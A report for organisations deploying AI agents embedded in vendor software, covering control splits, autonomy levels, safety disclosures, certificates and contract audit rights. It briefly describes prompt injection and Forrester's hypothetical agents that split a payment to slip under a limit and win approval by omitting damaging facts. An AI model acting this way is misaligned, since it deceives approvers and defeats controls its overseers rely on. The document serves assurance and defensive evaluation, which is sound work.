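# What deploying organisations can learn about AI agents built into the software they buy

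## How agents arrive in purchased software and who controls each part

An AI agent is software in which an AI model works towards a goal by choosing and carrying out steps, such as reading files, updating records or sending messages. Some organisations build their own agents, but many others get embedded agents, which come as features of products they already use for accounting, sales or office work. The vendor sells the software product. The model developer, often a different company, trained the AI model inside the agent. The deployer is the organisation that switches the agent on and uses it in its own work, and it must answer to its customers and staff for what the agent does.

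### One order, from email to quote

Business Central, Microsoft's accounting and operations suite for smaller firms, has a built-in Sales Order Agent that turns customers' emails into sales quotes and then into orders. In Microsoft's example, a lodge emails to ask for two tables and eight chairs by 2 March. A background process finds the email and opens a task, and one of the deployer's staff approves the request. The agent then looks for the sender's address in the registered contacts, searches the product list for the furniture, checks stock, fills in a quote and drafts a reply with the quote attached. Staff review the reply before it is sent. If the lodge accepts, the agent converts the quote into an order, and staff review its message about the order too.

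Microsoft's Sales Order Agent makes its choices using a language model, which it reaches through Azure OpenAI Service, Microsoft's cloud service for OpenAI's models. OpenAI trained the model and Microsoft built it into the agent, and the deployer has no control over either step. Microsoft's *FAQ for Sales Order Agent* names the service but not the specific model.

The harness is the vendor's code around the model. It supplies instructions, calls tools and usually writes the log. The instructions explain in ordinary language how to take an order. Microsoft keeps them in the agent's code, where users cannot see them, and does not support changing them. They matter a lot because nobody scripted the individual steps. The agent works through the same pages and buttons as a human user, reads captions, tooltips and error messages, and chooses its next action based on what it finds. Identical code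 may therefore behave differently for two deployers with different custom fields, and Microsoft advises thorough testing wherever a firm has added such fields.

Connectors link the agent to data and other systems. The main one here is a mailbox, which the deployer chooses and can read. According to Microsoft's *Set up Sales Order Agent*, the harness checks the mailbox every 20 seconds, using the mailbox access of whichever employee activated the agent. The deployer has less control over what arrives, since anyone who knows the address can send text to the agent.

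The deployer has more control over permissions. The agent has its own user account, and Microsoft supplies a default set of permissions that covers only what sales quotes require. An administrator cannot edit that set but can make a copy, edit it and assign it to the agent. Anything the agent creates or changes is recorded under its user ID, as an employee's work would be.

The deployer sets the remaining controls in its tenant, its separate space on the vendor's shared service. It names the reviewers, caps the number of emails per day and can switch the agent off. It also decides which incoming messages staff must check before the agent acts on them; the default is all of them. Staff can follow each task on a timeline of key steps, but they cannot open the stored prompts and responses, the text that went into and came out of the model. Microsoft keeps this text for 20 days, and only its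 own personnel can read it, during a support request.

### Routes of arrival

Agents enter an organisation most visibly as separately priced add-ons, which somebody has to decide to buy. The Sales Order Agent only partly fits this description. The company pays for its use through metered credits, but the agent is already in the product, and an administrator activates it by naming a mailbox.

Agents also come with updates to software the organisation already uses. In autumn 2025, HubSpot, which sells customer-records and marketing software, launched more than 20 new agents and assistants in a single release, along with a tool for customising them (HubSpot, 2025). An administrator may have to turn such a feature on, but if the vendor ships it already enabled, nobody at the deployer decides to adopt it.

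Finally, staff can configure agents themselves in a vendor's agent builder. In Copilot Studio, Microsoft's builder, an employee defines the actions an agent may choose from and can attach an event trigger, which starts the agent without a prompt when a file appears, a task closes or a set time passes. Once published, the agent reacts every time the event occurs. Microsoft's *Event trigger overview* warns that triggers run only on the credentials of the employee who made the agent, so colleagues who use it may reach data they could not open themselves. Administrators can block event triggers if they know that staff are building agents with them.

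A new supplier, a new contract or spending above some threshold usually triggers a purchasing review. An agent may arrive without any of these, through an update to an existing subscription or because someone built it in an afternoon with an agent builder. *Fairness Theatre* (2026), a paper on vendor-controlled early warning systems for students, describes the same gap in public bodies, where subscriptions, donations and purchases too cheap to attract oversight bring AI features into existing systems without review. The paper draws this from earlier research and gives no rate, so it shows that AI features arrive this way but not how often.

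Even a buyer who conducts a review may work from an incomplete list. MLex's *Research finds 'shadow AI' in vendor software poses growing privacy risk* reports that 64 percent of vendors had failed to disclose additional AI subprocessors, the outside companies that handle customers' data on a vendor's behalf.

### How common embedded agents are

There seems to be no sound count of agents, because official statistics measure AI use in general. Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) found that about 35% of businesses with ten or more employees used at least one AI technology in June 2026, up from about 12% in September 2023. Its categories include large language models and image processing but not agents. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts the overall share of firms using AI at between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026,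 and at 37% among firms with at least 250 employees. It has no figure for agents either.

These numbers also depend heavily on who answers and what they are asked. The ONS points to surveys of senior executives in which 71% of UK firms and 78% of US firms reported using AI, roughly double the ONS's own figure or more. A manager whose accounting package now includes an agent may not think of the firm as an AI user. JPMorganChase used payment records instead, identifying AI users among 4.6 million firms by what they paid for AI services, but this method leaves out AI features embedded in other applications.

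Industry surveys do cover agents, but among narrower groups. In May and June 2025, the research and advisory firm Gartner surveyed 360 managers of business applications at organisations with at least 250 employees (Gartner, 2025). Three quarters were piloting, deploying or already using some form of AI agent, but this figure combines trials with daily use, and agents built in-house with purchased ones. A second survey, of marketing-technology leaders, is more relevant to embedded agents. Among respondents with agents in pilots or production, 45% thought vendors' agents fell short of the promised business performance (Gartner, 2025). Gartner (2025) also forecast that 40% of enterprise applications would include task-specific agents by the end of 2026, up from less than 5%. The forecast concerns what vendors would ship, so it provides little evidence of what deployers have switched on.

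Most larger organisations were probably familiar with AI agents of some kind by mid-2025, at least through pilots. The share running agents embedded in purchased software in 2026 is unknown, and an organisation that wants to know how many its own software contains will have to count them itself.

### HubSpot Breeze as a joint product

Microsoft designs the Sales Order Agent, and the deployer adjusts it. With an agent builder, the deployer also does part of the design, and responsibility becomes harder to trace. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which documents 30 prominent agents as they stood at the end of 2025, uses HubSpot's Breeze Agents as its example of an agent builder.

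A Breeze user writes no code, only filling in fields in a prompt template. The user also decides whether an action needs approval. Approval is required by default, but agents that start automatically can run in the background without it. HubSpot supplies the orchestration, the code that passes work between the model and the tools. The platform selects the model, which is always one of OpenAI's. Tool permissions and user roles are the main restraints on the agent, which acts mainly on internal databases and organisational tools. Staufer and colleagues think this narrow reach naturally limits harm outside the organisation. They also found no documented way to stop a running Breeze agent.

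The paper describes the deployed agent as "a joint product of the platform and the business user", in which neither party fully controls or sees what the other contributed. HubSpot cannot anticipate every setting in which a customer will use the agent, and the customer cannot inspect how the underlying model behaves. Suppose a firm fills in a template so that each new web form updates a customer's record, and the agent overwrites a correct address with a wrong one. The template may have been ambiguous, the orchestration may have passed on the wrong field, or the model may have misread a clear instruction. The firm has the evidence about the template, HubSpot has most of the evidence about the orchestration, and investigating the model may require OpenAI's help. With ChatGPT Agent, by contrast, OpenAI controls both the model and the harness and can see something of the deployment, so it can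 investigate most of the chain itself.

Staufer and colleagues add that this kind of information asymmetry can lead to more robust solutions. In the Breeze case, though, they find that agent-specific guardrails become the user's responsibility.

### Levels of autonomy

How much the missing information matters depends partly on how much the agent does unattended. The Index grades this on the scale in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which describes each level by the role left to the user.

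| Level | User's role | Division of work |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | The user directs every action and the agent acts on command. |
| L2 | Collaborator | User and agent plan and act together, and the user can take over at any point. |
| L3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks the user for expertise and preferences. |
| L4 | Approver | The agent involves the user only when it fails, reaches a risky step or needs consent. |
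| L5 | Observer | The agent plans and does everything; the user can read activity logs and press an emergency off switch. |

Enterprise agents sit at different levels on this scale during design and in use. The design work is at L1 or L2, because a person chooses the agent's triggers, actions and limits on a visual canvas, sometimes with suggestions from an AI assistant. The finished agent starts when an event occurs, such as a new email or a changed database entry, instead of when a user prompts it. Since no person is present at the start, people's remaining roles are to answer the agent's questions (L3), approve its riskier steps (L4) or watch (L5). Staufer and colleagues place Breeze at L1 to L3 during design and at L5 once automatic triggers start it.

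A level therefore describes a configuration more than a product. On its default settings, the Sales Order Agent looks closest to L4, since staff check both incoming and outgoing messages. A deployer that relaxes the check on incoming mail moves the agent towards L5 without installing anything, and what the deployer learned about the agent under full review may no longer hold. An L4 label also does not guarantee that the approver is paying attention. Feng, McDonald and Zhang list how to prevent "meaningless approvals" among the open questions for that level.

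### What counts as assurance

Assurance is evidence good enough to rely on for a stated claim. The claim has to be stated first because the same evidence can be adequate for one claim and useless for another. Microsoft reports that it evaluated the Sales Order Agent on more than 70 accuracy test cases, including PDF purchase orders, blocked customers and requests for unauthorised discounts. This list, published without scores, is some evidence that Microsoft has tested the agent on such requests, but not that the agent will recognise a particular wholesaler's product names. Microsoft warns that cryptic abbreviations can reduce the quality of the output.

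Deployers often lack the right kind of evidence about the agents they buy. Forrester's *Does Your ‘Agent Governance’ End Up Governing Everything But The Agent Itself?* argues that the buyer of a third-party agent receives claims about its behaviour but no evidence of how that behaviour comes about. Staufer and colleagues warn that documents covering only the model can give false assurance, since tools and autonomy also shape what an agent does.

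A single verdict of "safe" would hide too much. Forrester imagines an agent that may pay out at most $1,000 per transaction and meets a $5,000 request with five transfers, each of which passes the check. Another of its imagined agents wins a manager's approval for a supplier by leaving out pending litigation and a failed quality audit. The first agent obeyed its permissions and the second obtained its approval, yet both defeated the purpose of the control. A deployer needs assurance on eight properties, and may have it for some and not for others:

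1. Task reliability is how often the agent completes its intended work correctly on the deployer's own data and requests.
2. Permission limits hold if the agent can reach and change only what the deployer has authorised, including through a series of steps that are each allowed.
3. Data handling covers where the information that the agent reads goes, who keeps it and for how long, and whether anybody trains a model on it.
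4. Resistance to prompt injection means that the agent keeps to its task when a document, message or web page contains hidden text that it might wrongly obey as an instruction.
5. Human approval is effective if the person who approves an action has the facts, the time and the authority to stop a bad one.
6. Traceability means that the deployer can reconstruct afterwards what the agent did, in response to what input and under whose authority.
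7. Stability across updates means that earlier findings about the agent still hold after the vendor changes the harness or replaces the model.
8. Absence of hidden or test-dependent misbehaviour means that the agent acts in live work as it did under test, and harbours no harmful behaviour that only untried conditions would bring out.

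## What vendor documents and certificates show

Product documentation, published safety tests, audit reports and certificates are the easiest evidence to get on these eight properties, because the vendor and its auditors have already written them. A deployer can read the public documents in an afternoon without asking the vendor for anything. But they have large gaps, and many describe the model or the vendor's organisation instead of the agent.

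### Safety disclosures for 30 agents

The 2025 AI Agent Index, the source of the Breeze example, is a broad survey of such documents. Staufer and colleagues screened 95 candidates and kept 30 prominent general-purpose agents: 12 chat applications with tools, 5 browser agents and 13 enterprise platforms for automating business tasks. They filled in 45 fields for each agent, covering subjects such as ownership, tools, approval requirements and safety tests. They used only public information, including what they could see by opening an account, and did not test how any agent behaved. Each of the seven annotators handled certain categories of field for all 30 agents, and at least one colleague reviewed each entry. Developers had four weeks to correct the results. About a quarter replied, but only four sent substantive comments.

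Eight of the 45 fields concern safety. They cover guardrails, containment, the types of risk evaluated, the developer's own safety results, third-party testing, benchmark scores, schemes for reporting vulnerabilities, and known incidents. Of the 240 safety entries, 135 were empty.

| Type of agent | Empty safety fields | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise platforms | 69 of 104 | 66% |
| Browser agents | 24 of 40 | 60% |
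| Chat applications | 42 of 96 | 44% |
| All | 135 of 240 | 56% |

For 25 of the 30 agents, Staufer and colleagues found no internal safety results, and for 23 they found no information on third-party testing. Only four had an agent-specific system card, a published account of how the developer tested the whole system and not only its model: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. None of these is an enterprise platform. Vendors of enterprise platforms mostly treated safety as a matter of compliance and data security. (Readers may come across lower counts, such as 63% for enterprise agents, in the press release University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*. It dates from February 2026, and the figures here come from a later version of the paper.)

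An empty field does not prove that the vendor ran no tests, since the vendor may show its results only to customers or to nobody. The annotators wrote "None found" when they could find no public information, and "None" only when they had confirmed that something did not exist. Microsoft, for instance, reports that its own testers attack Microsoft 365 Copilot and that it commissions outside penetration tests. According to the AI Agent Index's *Copilot Agents* entry, the public page omits the findings and refers readers to Microsoft's Service Trust Portal. A deployer who finds an empty field should ask the vendor before drawing a conclusion.

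Even a filled field may not prove much. Entries that aren't blank average 14 words. HubSpot has said publicly that a firm called PacketLabs carried out penetration testing on Breeze, but not what the testers tried or found. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety fields, but its entry for internal safety evaluations refers to a section on agentic misuse in the system card for a model, Claude Opus 4.5.

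The Index also leaves out many of the agents built into business software. Staufer and colleagues excluded agents built for a single domain, so Microsoft's Sales Order Agent would not qualify. Where a vendor offered both an agent builder and ready-made agents, they focused on what customers could build. The 66% figure is good evidence of what a buyer would have found by searching for an enterprise platform's safety documents at the end of 2025. It is weaker evidence about ready-made embedded agents, and provides little information about what vendors test in private.

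### Why a model card does not describe the agent

In the University of Cambridge press release, Staufer criticised the many developers who focus on the safety of the underlying model and disclose little or nothing about the agent built on it. A deployer who asks a vendor about an agent's safety may likewise receive a link to the model card, which is the developer's published description of the model, its tests and its limits.

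Suppose the card reports that the model ignored 95% of malicious instructions hidden in test documents. The vendor then builds the model into an accounting agent, adding its own instructions, a connector that converts emails into text, tools that can change orders, and perhaps a filter that removes some attacks before the model reads them. Each of these could raise or lower the 95%, and nobody can work out the new figure from the card. Other failures hardly involve the model, such as a bug in the harness that stops the approval message from appearing, or a connector with access to the wrong mailbox. Even a model that works perfectly will not prevent the damage from these.

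The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) is a start-up that certifies and insures agents. In its *Response to Consultation* to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, AIUC wrote that an assessment of the model alone "cannot establish whether this configured deployment is appropriately controlled". AIUC profits from assessing whole deployments, but its argument is sound even if readers don't trust the company. It lists what an assessment may need to cover besides the model, including instructions, memory, data sources, tools, credentials, approval points, spending limits and monitoring. The vendor or the deployer sets most of these after the model developer has finished its tests.

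A deployer may not have the right model card. Salesforce provides cards for the models it owns, but its Agentforce platform also supports models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, according to the AI Agent Index. A customer using one of those models needs its developer's card and needs to know which version is running. Microsoft's Copilot agents use several models, and the selection changes with updates.

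Model cards are still worth reading for their warnings. If a developer reports that its model often invents facts or follows hidden instructions, an agent built on that model probably has the same weakness unless the vendor has addressed it. Good results in a model card are a less reliable guide to how the agent will behave.

A system card comes closer to what a deployer needs, because it covers the developer's tests of the model together with its tools and controls. But those tests may have little to do with the deployer's own concerns. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT Agent for, among other things, compliance with its usage policies, hallucinations, fairness, cyber capabilities and help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. A wholesaler would learn something about misuse from these tests, but almost nothing about how often an agent picks the wrong product from a catalogue.

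### Copilot Cowork, claim by claim

Copilot Cowork is an agent inside Microsoft 365 that sends emails, schedules meetings, posts messages and edits files on an employee's behalf. It runs on Anthropic's models, which as of June 2026 included Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, and uses the technology behind Anthropic's Claude Cowork. According to *Copilot Cowork now available in Frontier*, Microsoft's notice to administrators about the early-access release, the agent was on by default for eligible tenants and required no action from administrators.

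Microsoft documents Cowork in an application card, which covers the harness and its controls as well as the model. The format is fairly new; Microsoft moved its Transparency Note for Microsoft 365 Copilot into such a card in February 2026 and retired the note. The Cowork card is detailed by the standards of the Index, so its gaps are unlikely to come from a lack of effort.

Readers can assess such a document by asking what evidence would settle each claim. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, calls a claim auditable when it specifies the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records needed and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. "Our agent is safe" is not auditable because it specifies none of these. The table applies a simpler version of this test to seven of Microsoft's claims.

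| What Microsoft states | What it has measured and published | What a deployer could check |
|---|---|---|
| Cowork asks for approval before it sends, posts, schedules or modifies files. | It tested for actions without proper approval, but gives no results. | Whether the request appears for each kind of action, including in scheduled tasks |
| Cowork reaches only what the user's account can reach. | It tested for bypassed permissions, but gives no results. | Whether a test account can get Cowork to open a file it has no right to |
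| Cowork carries out multi-step tasks reliably. | It measured task completion and the accuracy of recipients, dates and content, but gives no scores. | Accuracy on a sample of the deployer's own tasks |
| Microsoft tests for attacks, including "indirect jailbreak", and has developed mitigations. | It gives no success rates. | Whether planted instructions work, although a pass covers only the attacks tried |
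| Nobody uses prompts, responses or the organisation's data to train foundation models. | Nothing | The contract; the deployer cannot observe training |
| Cowork cannot delete files or folders in OneDrive or SharePoint. | Nothing | A direct attempt in a test folder |
| Cowork shows each step as it works. | Nothing | Whether the displayed steps match records from other systems |

Microsoft calls approval Cowork's primary safety mechanism and promises in the product's card that it "ensures no irreversible action is taken without explicit human consent". However, a user can select "Don't ask again" for a type of action, and the permission then lasts until the conversation ends. Once a user does this for emails, later ones in that conversation may go out without anyone having read them. Users can also schedule tasks to run automatically, and the card does not explain who approves an email that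 such a task produces. Cowork may wait for approval, which a quick test could confirm. The promise is safest to read as meaning that a person has approved either this action or an earlier one of the same type in the same conversation.

In Zhao's terms, the approval claim has something like a policy but no version, period or named record. A deployer could supply these. For example, it could specify all external emails sent through Cowork in March, require an approval for each one, and name the approval log and the mail gateway's delivery log as the records. Under Zhao's rule, one email without an approval would contradict the claim, complete records with an approval for every email would support it, and missing records would leave it undecidable. The deployer would have to find out whether it can get the approval log.

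The card has a long evaluation section but gives no results, number of test cases or pass mark. For quality, Microsoft lists standard measures such as groundedness (whether the source material supports the response) and measures made for an agent, such as whether Cowork finished every step and used the right recipients. Language models graded much of the output. The card also does not identify the version of Cowork tested, although Zhao treats naming the tested object and version as a minimum for an evaluation claim. Microsoft ran the tests with the safety components in place, which makes them more relevant than tests of the model alone. Deployers can mainly use the tests as a list of failures that Microsoft considered plausible, such as emails to unintended recipients, and then test for those failures themselves.

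Some of the firmest information is in the limitations Microsoft lists for Cowork. They are specific enough to act on, and Microsoft has less reason to exaggerate its product's weaknesses than its strengths. Users can write up to 50 custom "skills", which are instructions for a new kind of work, and Microsoft does not validate them. Outside companies supply some of the plugins. A deployer that adds a custom skill or an outside plugin is running a combination that Microsoft has probably never evaluated. Microsoft also warns against relying on Cowork without human review where accuracy must be guaranteed, as in legal filings.

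The card gives little indication of how stable the agent will be across updates. Microsoft writes that the models "include" the two named, so the agent may use others, and a web page can change without notice. A deployer that relies on such a page should save a dated copy so that it can later show what the vendor was promising when the agent went live.

### SOC 2, ISO/IEC 42001 and penetration tests

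Most large vendors can supply outside evidence as well as their own claims. The most common kinds predate agents or were not designed around them, but deployers will see them in almost every purchase.

SOC 2 is a type of audit report defined by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. An accounting firm examines a vendor's controls against criteria for security and, if the vendor chooses, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A Type 1 report gives the auditor's opinion on whether the controls were suitably designed on a particular date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually three to twelve months, and lists the auditor's tests and any exceptions.

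A software vendor might have a rule that engineers lose access to customer data within a day of leaving the company. For a Type 1 report, the auditor checks that the vendor has a procedure for this and that the procedure would enforce the rule if followed. For a Type 2 report, the auditor also takes a sample of people who left during the period the report covers and compares their last day with the date their accounts closed. The Type 2 report is therefore much stronger evidence that the vendor follows the rule. Neither audit requires anyone to test how the agent responds to instructions.

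A deployer reading a SOC 2 report should start with the description of the system, which may cover the vendor's main product but omit an agent launched later. The dates also matter, because a report on the year to March does not cover a harness that the vendor rewrote in June. Vendors often issue a letter covering the time since the report and stating that nothing important has changed, but the auditor has not checked this claim.

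Two other parts of the report show the limits of the auditor's opinion. Vendors may "carve out" their suppliers, which leaves the suppliers' controls outside the audit. If the model developer is carved out, the report does not show how the developer handles the data it receives. The report also lists controls that the auditor assumes the customer has in place, such as removing former employees' accounts and reviewing who has administrator rights. A customer that neglects these controls cannot rely on the conclusions that depend on them.

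A vendor's certificate doesn't cover the customer's share of the work, which can be large for agents. Microsoft asks organisations that deploy Cowork to decide who gets access, evaluate plugins, teach staff what they are approving and monitor staff feedback. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* gives auditors ways to check, among other things, whether the customer's policies set out who is responsible for what, whether it examines how employees use AI tools, and whether anybody follows up audit findings until they are closed.

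ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, which are the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and reviews an organisation uses to govern its AI. An accredited certification body audits the organisation, and a certificate normally lasts three years, with yearly surveillance audits. The scope statement shows which products and parts of the company the certificate covers. Salesforce obtained certification for Agentforce, AI Platform and Slack AI, so a customer using another Salesforce AI feature would need to check whether that feature falls under one of those names. A certificate with the right scope is evidence that Salesforce has a working process for finding and treating AI risks, but it does not show which risks remain in a particular agent.

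In a penetration test, specialists try to break into a product within an agreed scope and time, so it tests the software itself, unlike an audit of procedures. Customers usually get a summary with the dates, the scope, the number of findings by severity and whether the vendor has fixed them. Traditional penetration tests look for flaws such as one that lets a customer read another's data, and they cover prompt injection only if the scope includes it. The AI Agent Index records that Microsoft's outside assessments of Microsoft 365 Copilot cover both traditional vulnerabilities and a list of common weaknesses in language-model applications from OWASP, a software-security non-profit. A summary that mentions neither prompt injection nor such a list probably describes an ordinary web-application test.

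Security and privacy credentials do not show how accurately an agent does its work, however many a vendor holds. Besides SOC 2 Type II, Agentforce's entry in the AI Agent Index lists ISO 27001 for information security, PCI DSS for payment cards, HIPAA for American health data, and government security assessments from Australia and the United States. These all matter to customers with the relevant data, but a vendor could meet every one of them with an agent that regularly misreads purchase orders.

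### AIUC-1, a certificate made for agents

AIUC launched AIUC-1 in 2025 to cover what these schemes leave out. It has more than 50 controls under six headings: safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society. The company gives the example of an agent that handles refunds. To prevent improper payments, AIUC would look for evidence that the agent can use only approved tools (control D003.1), that it has transaction limits (D003.2) and that the vendor keeps records of its tool calls (D003.3). Human approval of sensitive actions (D003.4) can also be added. Independent testers then try to make the agent take unauthorised actions, reach restricted data and decide matters outside its remit (D004.1), which a SOC 2 audit would not normally include.

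According to Schellman, the first accredited auditor for the scheme, AIUC's team first helps the vendor close gaps in its policies and technical controls. AIUC then tests the system in production for hallucinations, prompt injection, data leaks, unsafe tool calls and harmful output. The auditor then reviews the evidence and decides whether the vendor conforms. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* describes a similar division of work, in which BSI, the British standards and certification company, audits governance, policies and operational controls. The tests are repeated every quarter and the control reviews every year, according to the public registry entry for Fieldguide, a maker of audit software (Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Fieldguide, Inc* (2026)).

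Part of AIUC-1 still concerns paperwork. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists requirements that include documented plans for harmful outputs and for hallucinations that cost customers money, and a list of system changes that need approval. These documents are sensible for a vendor to have, but they show how it has prepared, and the evidence of how the agent behaves comes from the tests. A buyer would need the report itself to learn how many attacks the testers tried, how many succeeded and what counted as a pass.

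The scheme's independence is open to question. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, points out that AIUC writes the framework, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. He compares this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when the companies that needed good ratings paid the agencies that issued them. AIUC's founders reply that the insurance gives them a reason to be strict, since they lose money if a certified agent causes losses. This argument is reasonable, but its strength depends on how much of the risk AIUC itself carries and which losses the policies cover, and buyers can't learn either from a certificate.

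Zeltser also notes that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides what to submit, and with which tools and data flows. He advises buyers to find out exactly which agent, tools and model versions the audit covered, and to ask for the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit. For the controls on safety and society, he advises looking at the tests themselves, since a vendor may be able to satisfy some of those controls with documentation alone.

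### How much weight certificates can bear

Certificates are useful mainly because one auditor can inspect a vendor on behalf of all its customers, at a small fraction of the cost of separate inspections. A vendor with ten thousand customers cannot let each of them inspect its offices and systems, and most would not know what to look for. A firm with twenty employees, for example, has little chance of examining Microsoft's access controls any other way.

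Auditors can also check things that customers cannot test. For example, Microsoft reserves the Sales Order Agent's stored prompts and responses for its own support work. A deployer could not learn from experiments in its own tenant whether other Microsoft employees can also read them, but an auditor with access lists and support records could. For data handling and the vendor's side of permission limits, a Type 2 report with the right scope is probably better evidence than anything a deployer could collect itself.

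The auditor's independence from the vendor is limited because the vendor chooses and pays the firm. Zeltser writes that audit firms compete for repeat business and that promises of "fast and easy" audits have threatened the credibility of SOC reports. The reports still have some value, but buyers have reason to read the auditor's tests and exceptions rather than rely on the logo on the vendor's website.

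The bigger limitation is that most schemes examine processes, not behaviour. Under a draft requirement from HITRUST, which runs a certification programme for information security, the vendor must assess the security of its AI system at least once a year, for example by penetration testing or red teaming (simulated attacks), and take appropriate measures based on the results. The assessor examines the vendor's policies and evidence of its procedures. A vendor whose agent resisted almost every attack and a vendor whose agent failed many of them could both meet this requirement and receive certificates that look the same, as long as the second had dealt with the risks in a way the assessor accepted.

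Change control has a similar problem. An auditor may confirm that the vendor reviewed and approved every update to the agent over twelve months. For a conventional program, this gives fair confidence that the product still works, because engineers can often predict what a change will do. But if an update replaces the model, the agent may handle ambiguous emails differently from the week before, even if the vendor properly reviewed and approved the update.

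Deployers can also make a certificate out of date. AIUC lists changes that should trigger a new assessment, including changes to the model, instructions, tools, data sources, permissions and approval thresholds. An administrator can alter several of these from a settings page. A certificate issued for an agent that asks for approval before every payment is poor evidence about the same agent once a customer has turned that requirement off. AIUC therefore recommends that high-risk deployments have their own written conclusion identifying the system assessed, the evidence, the remaining risks, the person accountable and the changes that require reassessment. A small deployer could write a one-page version.

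### Efforts to improve the documents

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is trying to standardise AI documentation. In July 2026 it published the first public draft of *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), which it intends to submit to the international standards process. Any resulting standard would be voluntary. NIST invited comments on the draft until 16 September 2026, and the revised version may be final.

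The draft covers only datasets and models. Amironesei and Dunietz explain that practices for documenting whole AI systems are less mature, so "they have been left to future work". They define a model narrowly, as its architecture and parameters, which excludes even the filters that developers commonly run on a model's output. They considered including such components but found no principled way to decide which ones. Such a line is hard to draw, because an agent's tools, instructions and permissions differ from one customer to the next. With this scope, the standard would leave out most of what separates Copilot Cowork from the Claude models inside it.

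Even for models, the basic template requires little. Of its eight main fields, only the one identifying the model is required. Governance is recommended. Evaluation, which would contain evidence of the model's quality and fitness for use, is optional, as are intended use, training and maintenance. A developer could apparently conform without reporting any test results. A precise identifier would still be useful to deployers, who often cannot tell which version of a model they are using.

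The draft also allows anyone to write a "profile", an extension for a particular industry or level of risk that can make optional fields required. A group of hospitals or banks could write one that requires evaluation results and ask its vendors to use models documented to that standard. This might achieve more than waiting for the general template to become stricter, although the documents would still be about models.

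The Center for Democracy & Technology, an American civil-society group, has asked NIST for stronger guidance on documenting whole systems, as CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance* reports. In comments submitted in September 2026, Zhao made two narrower proposals. The first is that developers document the definitions of a model's tools together with the model, version by version. The second is that every evaluation record identify exactly what was evaluated, which would fill one of the gaps in the Cowork card with almost no effort from the vendor.

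Vendors can pass on only what model developers tell them, and the latest measurements of developers' openness are discouraging. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) assessed how open the developers of large general-purpose models are about their work. According to the project's website (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025), 13 companies were scored on 100 indicators, and the average was 41, down 17 points from 2024. Some of the fall reflects stricter indicators, so it does not show that every company disclosed less. Of the companies contacted, 30% agreed to submit a transparency report, compared with 74% a year earlier.

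The scores ranged from 95 for IBM to 14 for xAI and Midjourney. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses did much better than the rest, which suggests that business customers may have some influence over what developers disclose. But OpenAI, Google and Amazon scored zero on basic information about the model, such as its size, architecture and components. Customers of HubSpot's Breeze, which depends on OpenAI's models, therefore lack this information, and HubSpot may be unable to provide it.

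The Transparency Index has limits as a guide for deployers. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists OpenAI's o3 and Claude 4 among the models assessed, and developers have since released several newer generations. A high score, such as IBM's 95, also means that a company discloses a lot, not that its models are safe.

According to Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts*, model providers increasingly share information privately, and both voluntary commitments and recent laws focus more on private disclosure. Regulators and very large customers may learn more as a result. But some information may stop being public, so a small deployer that relies on public documents could end up knowing less unless its contract or the law entitles it to ask for the rest.

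## What contracts and laws entitle a deployer to inspect

Most deployers accept a vendor's standard terms, which largely determine what they can learn beyond the public documents. The most important clause is the audit right, which lets a deployer inspect the vendor's systems, records or controls, itself or through an appointed auditor. Contracts may also cover access to logs, notice of incidents and of changes to models or suppliers, permission to run security tests, and the right to switch a feature off.

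Nobody seems to have reliably counted how often AI contracts include these rights. Vendors and large customers usually keep negotiated contracts confidential, so researchers mostly have to rely on published terms. These show what a vendor offers everyone, but not what a bank or ministry has negotiated. Small customers, though, probably get only the published terms.

### Standard terms at Salesforce and Microsoft

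Many vendors offer an audit right because European law requires it. Under Article 28 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a company that handles personal data for a customer must provide the information needed to demonstrate compliance, and must allow and contribute to audits, including inspections. The article does not specify how often a customer may inspect, who pays, or whether the vendor may offer a report before an inspection.

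Salesforce's *Data Processing Addendum* (2026) lets a customer ask in writing for the company's latest certificates and outside audit reports. The customer can request an on-site audit if these are not enough to demonstrate compliance, if Salesforce has notified it of a data incident, or if the law or a regulator requires one. In ordinary circumstances, then, the customer gets a SOC 2 report instead of an inspection unless it can explain what the report doesn't show.

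A customer may carry out one on-site audit a year, with at least three weeks' notice, and must agree the scope, timing and length with Salesforce beforehand. The customer must reimburse Salesforce for the resources used and pay for any auditor it appoints, who must not be a competitor. Salesforce can adapt the scope to protect other customers' information. A large bank could afford this, but the right probably has little practical value for a firm with twenty employees.

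The audit covers only how Salesforce handles personal data. If a firm suspects that its Agentforce agent keeps customers' messages for longer than Salesforce promised, an on-site audit could settle the question, because an auditor can look at the storage systems and deletion records. The audit right is unlikely to help if the firm suspects that the agent often misunderstands what customers want, since an agent can give bad answers without breaching any data protection duty.

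Salesforce also notifies customers of new subprocessors, but only if they subscribe to the notifications. A customer then has 30 days to object. Salesforce must make reasonable efforts to offer a way to avoid using the new subprocessor, and if it can't do so within 60 days at most, the customer may cancel the affected services and get back the fees it has prepaid for them. However, a firm that runs its whole sales operation on Salesforce will rarely want to cancel.

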